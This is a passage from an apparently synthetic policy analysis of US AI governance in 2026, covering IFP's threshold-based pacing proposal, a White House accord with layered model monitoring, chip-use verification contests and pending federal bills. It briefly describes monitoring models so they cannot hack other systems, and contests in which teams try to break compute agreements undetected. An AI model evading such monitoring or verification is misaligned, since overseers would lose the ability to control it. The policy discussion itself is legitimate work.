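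This is much closer to a work plan than CSET's list of options. But the section provides no money, names no indicators and sets no trigger. The committee also ends eleven months after its report is due, so nobody will have to update the analysis in 2028 unless Congress renews the committee.

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any meeting of the committee by early December 2026. The committee may have met privately, since the law requires only the unclassified report to be public. The department may not give this kind of work enough staff. Congress's auditors found that a different office, which the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

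### The Institute for Progress and if-then pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would be dangerous, but they gave little evidence and didn't name specific policies.

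The Institute for Progress assessed their argument and made 23 recommendations. Saif Khan, a former CSET semiconductor analyst who co-wrote CSET's workshop report, was one of the lead authors. The institute found good evidence that AI was doing more of the research, but limited evidence that this was speeding up progress. The case that it would cause serious harm rested mostly on qualitative arguments.

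They still thought the government should prepare, because the harm could be severe and because a frightened public might push politicians into bad laws, such as a broad ban on new data centres. The second reason should appeal even to people who think the danger is exaggerated.

IFP set five criteria for any measure the government takes now:

1. It should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
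2. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It should not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third criterion describes a low-regret measure. The fourth matters because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't.

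Under IFP's conditional version of pacing, officials would first work out which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer or making society more resilient. For example, if a company's models began to improve as much in a week as they used to in six months, and this crossed a threshold, the company could keep using all its chips, but it would use fewer of them to build the next model.

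A threshold might also help the two camps from CSET's workshop to agree. People who expect progress to stall would give up little by accepting a limit they think no company will reach. IFP asked CAISI to set the thresholds, rather than proposing a number itself, in guidelines that would also cover what human supervision automated research needs and how companies would move their resources. Crossing a threshold would require officials to consider a response but not to make one, much as RAND had advised.

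The weakest part of the plan is its supply of data. IFP wants companies to publish figures on how far they have automated their research, but it opposes a law requiring this. It would reserve legal requirements for risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how a model should behave. A company close to a threshold would have a strong reason to keep its figures private. IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies, which would help if the companies let those staff see the relevant evidence.

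CAISI would need far more people for all this. IFP asked for at least $84 million a year, the sum it had earlier recommended for 184 staff. At that rate, about $457,000 per employee, the administration's requested $27 million would pay for about 59 people and the existing $10 million for about 22. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, had also recommended more money, $50 million to $100 million a year, and OpenAI asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

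### Checking what other countries do

Pacing in the United States alone could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. IFP therefore devoted six recommendations to ways to check how companies and governments use their AI chips. One method would record a data centre's power use to infer what kind of work it does, without revealing the data it processes. Another would rerun a small sample of the data centre's computations to see whether they match what the owner reported.

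These tools are immature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. IFP proposed a consortium of government, industry and philanthropies to develop them. In one proposed contest, teams would receive small computing clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one.

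Without such tools, governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Because the research takes time, funding it now is a good way to keep options open.

IFP also estimated how long defenders have to prepare. Chinese and openly available models trail the best American ones by around eight months, and AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. At those rates, the best models would become about three times as capable in the time it took the others to reach the best models' current level. Toner's adaptation buffer would therefore be short, and new buffers would keep starting before the previous ones had ended.

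IFP and CSET favoured many of the same measures, but IFP was more specific about who should carry them out:

| | CSET's workshop report | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| Data on automated research | Governments could ask for it or require it | Companies should publish it voluntarily |
| CAISI | An existing channel for voluntary disclosure | $84 million a year and staff inside companies |
| Trigger for government action | None | Thresholds for CAISI to write |
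| Emergency plans | Write them for a sudden jump in capabilities | CAISI guidelines written with companies and outside experts |
| International agreements | Little detail | A consortium to develop verification tools |

IFP could go further than CSET because it was presenting its authors' own views, not summarising a workshop whose participants disagreed. On disclosure, however, CSET left open a stronger option than IFP recommended.

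### From the June order to the September accord

By then, the administration had already shown it could act before experts agreed about AGI. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government review of advanced models before release. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos model. The administration lifted the controls around the start of July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). IFP links the restrictions to the model's ability to find weaknesses in software.

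Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026) describes a more lasting result of the June order. On 14 July, six weeks after the order, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that works with AI developers and infrastructure operators to find software vulnerabilities. It was a low-regret measure with named owners.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. The administration rejected a slowdown. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, who called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach, and reports that Trump thought China would benefit from American restrictions.

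Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met that week. Axios reported that the meeting produced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue between the two governments, with another exchange due by November. IFP had wanted the United States to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. The announced channel would help after an accident, but it doesn't commit either country to a limit or a review.

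On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

- The companies monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
- Internal teams check that this monitoring works and fix any problems.
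- Outside auditors test the controls independently.
- An independent committee of each company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The first layer covers training, so the accord applies to unreleased systems. The accord also includes a promise of audits, which California's SB 53 dropped as a requirement. But it provides no means of enforcement, and Trump called it only "morally binding". AP reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance. None of the four layers requires a company to measure how much of its research AI has automated.

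On the same day, Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. For now the two terms have the same legal meaning, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), though the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition. The change makes official documents harder to interpret, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, and a warning about "super intelligence" could now refer to such a machine or to an ordinary chatbot.

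In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so it should appear around 1 February 2027, a day after the Pentagon committee's report is due. Ordering the review is not the same as putting off decisions, but it doesn't commit anyone to act on the results.

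In October, without waiting for the assessment, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Force, and both he and Trump stressed that they would enforce existing law. But Ferguson also warned that companies might use fears about safety to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors. Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel companies to produce evidence, but its questions concern possible violations of consumer law, not the pace of AI progress.

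### The reasons officials gave

Federal officials rarely defended these decisions by saying that the future of AI was uncertain.

| Decision in 2026 | Stated reason | Kind of reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request more money for CAISI | To "accelerate AI innovation" and American dominance over competitors | Innovation and competition | House Science Committee |
| Refuse a slowdown | "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" | Competition | MeriTalk |
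| Choose "tremendous self-policing" over broad legislation | To promote domestic development | Innovation | Baker Botts |
| Create the Super Intelligence Force | So that America "continues to lead the World" | Competition | Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) |
| Move CAISI officials to the White House | Coordination problems | Administration | CNA |

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance also praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. Officials gave these reasons in public, and lobbying or electoral concerns may have mattered more. But officials who wanted an excuse could easily have cited experts' uncertainty, and they mostly didn't. Uncertainty about AI's future appears more clearly as a reason to plan, in the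 Pentagon committee's duty to study several time horizons.

This limits what better measurement could have achieved. An official who refuses a slowdown because China would keep going won't change his mind when he learns that AI is progressing faster. He may instead conclude that the American lead has become more valuable. IFP's verification tools address this objection more directly than CSET's indicators, because they could show whether China was keeping its side of an agreement.

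### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives also passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Supporters argued that companies could not innovate, or stay ahead of China, under fifty sets of rules. CSET's analysts replied in *The Hill* that the ban would harm innovation and national security, because states were already building the expertise that good oversight needs. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. It would have lasted until 2035, later than many company leaders expect AGI, and nothing in it would have triggered an earlier review.

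In December 2025 Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill that would limit state laws and build federal capacity. According to the vendor blog Tech Jack Solutions, it would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, more than IFP's minimum. Such a deal could give the country one set of rules and a well-staffed office to apply them. But if Congress blocked state laws and then failed to appropriate the money, the country would lose California's reports and get little in return.

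Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act followed in July. Like SB 53, it would require developers to submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal models. It would also require them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, a deadline California dropped when SB 1047 failed. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover an internal model that has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This comes close to a trigger, since a demonstrated ability would create a duty to report. Congress or an agency would still have to decide how much acceleration is material.

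The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, which changed the prospects for these bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, which would address the subject of CSET's workshop far more directly than the accord does. Trahan will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could still veto it.

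House members of both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to investigate AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond, which would partly make up for CAISI's silence. But it has no testing laboratory and would depend on its members' contacts in industry and government.

Congress moved fastest on chip exports, where IFP had asked for tighter controls. By late November, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding new limits to the next defence act. Lau and colleagues attribute much of the momentum to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a customer suspected of smuggling chips to China. A recommendation can therefore succeed for reasons that have little to do with the evidence for it.

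### How much of this can CSET claim?

CSET makes modest claims about the Action Plan. Its annual report quotes CSET analyst Owen Daniels, who told BBC News that parts of the plan were promising "in terms of recommendations that we previously made to the government". He added that carrying them out would be the major challenge, and he was right, because CAISI lacked money and leaders. His remark shows that the plan overlapped with CSET's advice, but other groups had also wanted the government to test frontier models. CSET wrote only that the workshop would help it provide expertise to policymakers as automated research grew, and did not credit the workshop with any law or order.

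The evidence that CSET influenced the Pentagon committee is even weaker. Senator Mike Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" on 31 July 2025 (US Congress, 2025), almost six months before CSET published its workshop report. Officials might have heard about the workshop discussions privately, but the published report can't have inspired the bill. Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the committee among its successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

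IFP provides the best evidence of CSET's influence from outside CSET. It says its list of information companies should disclose builds on CSET's findings, and many of the items closely match the workshop's indicators, including messy tasks, the gap between internal and public models, and researchers' own impressions. The confirmation is not fully independent, because Khan worked on both documents, and it shows influence on another think tank, not on the government. If Trahan's new bill requires companies to disclose some of these indicators, the link to CSET will be easier to trace, though by then IFP, the companies' own employees and METR will all have made similar requests.
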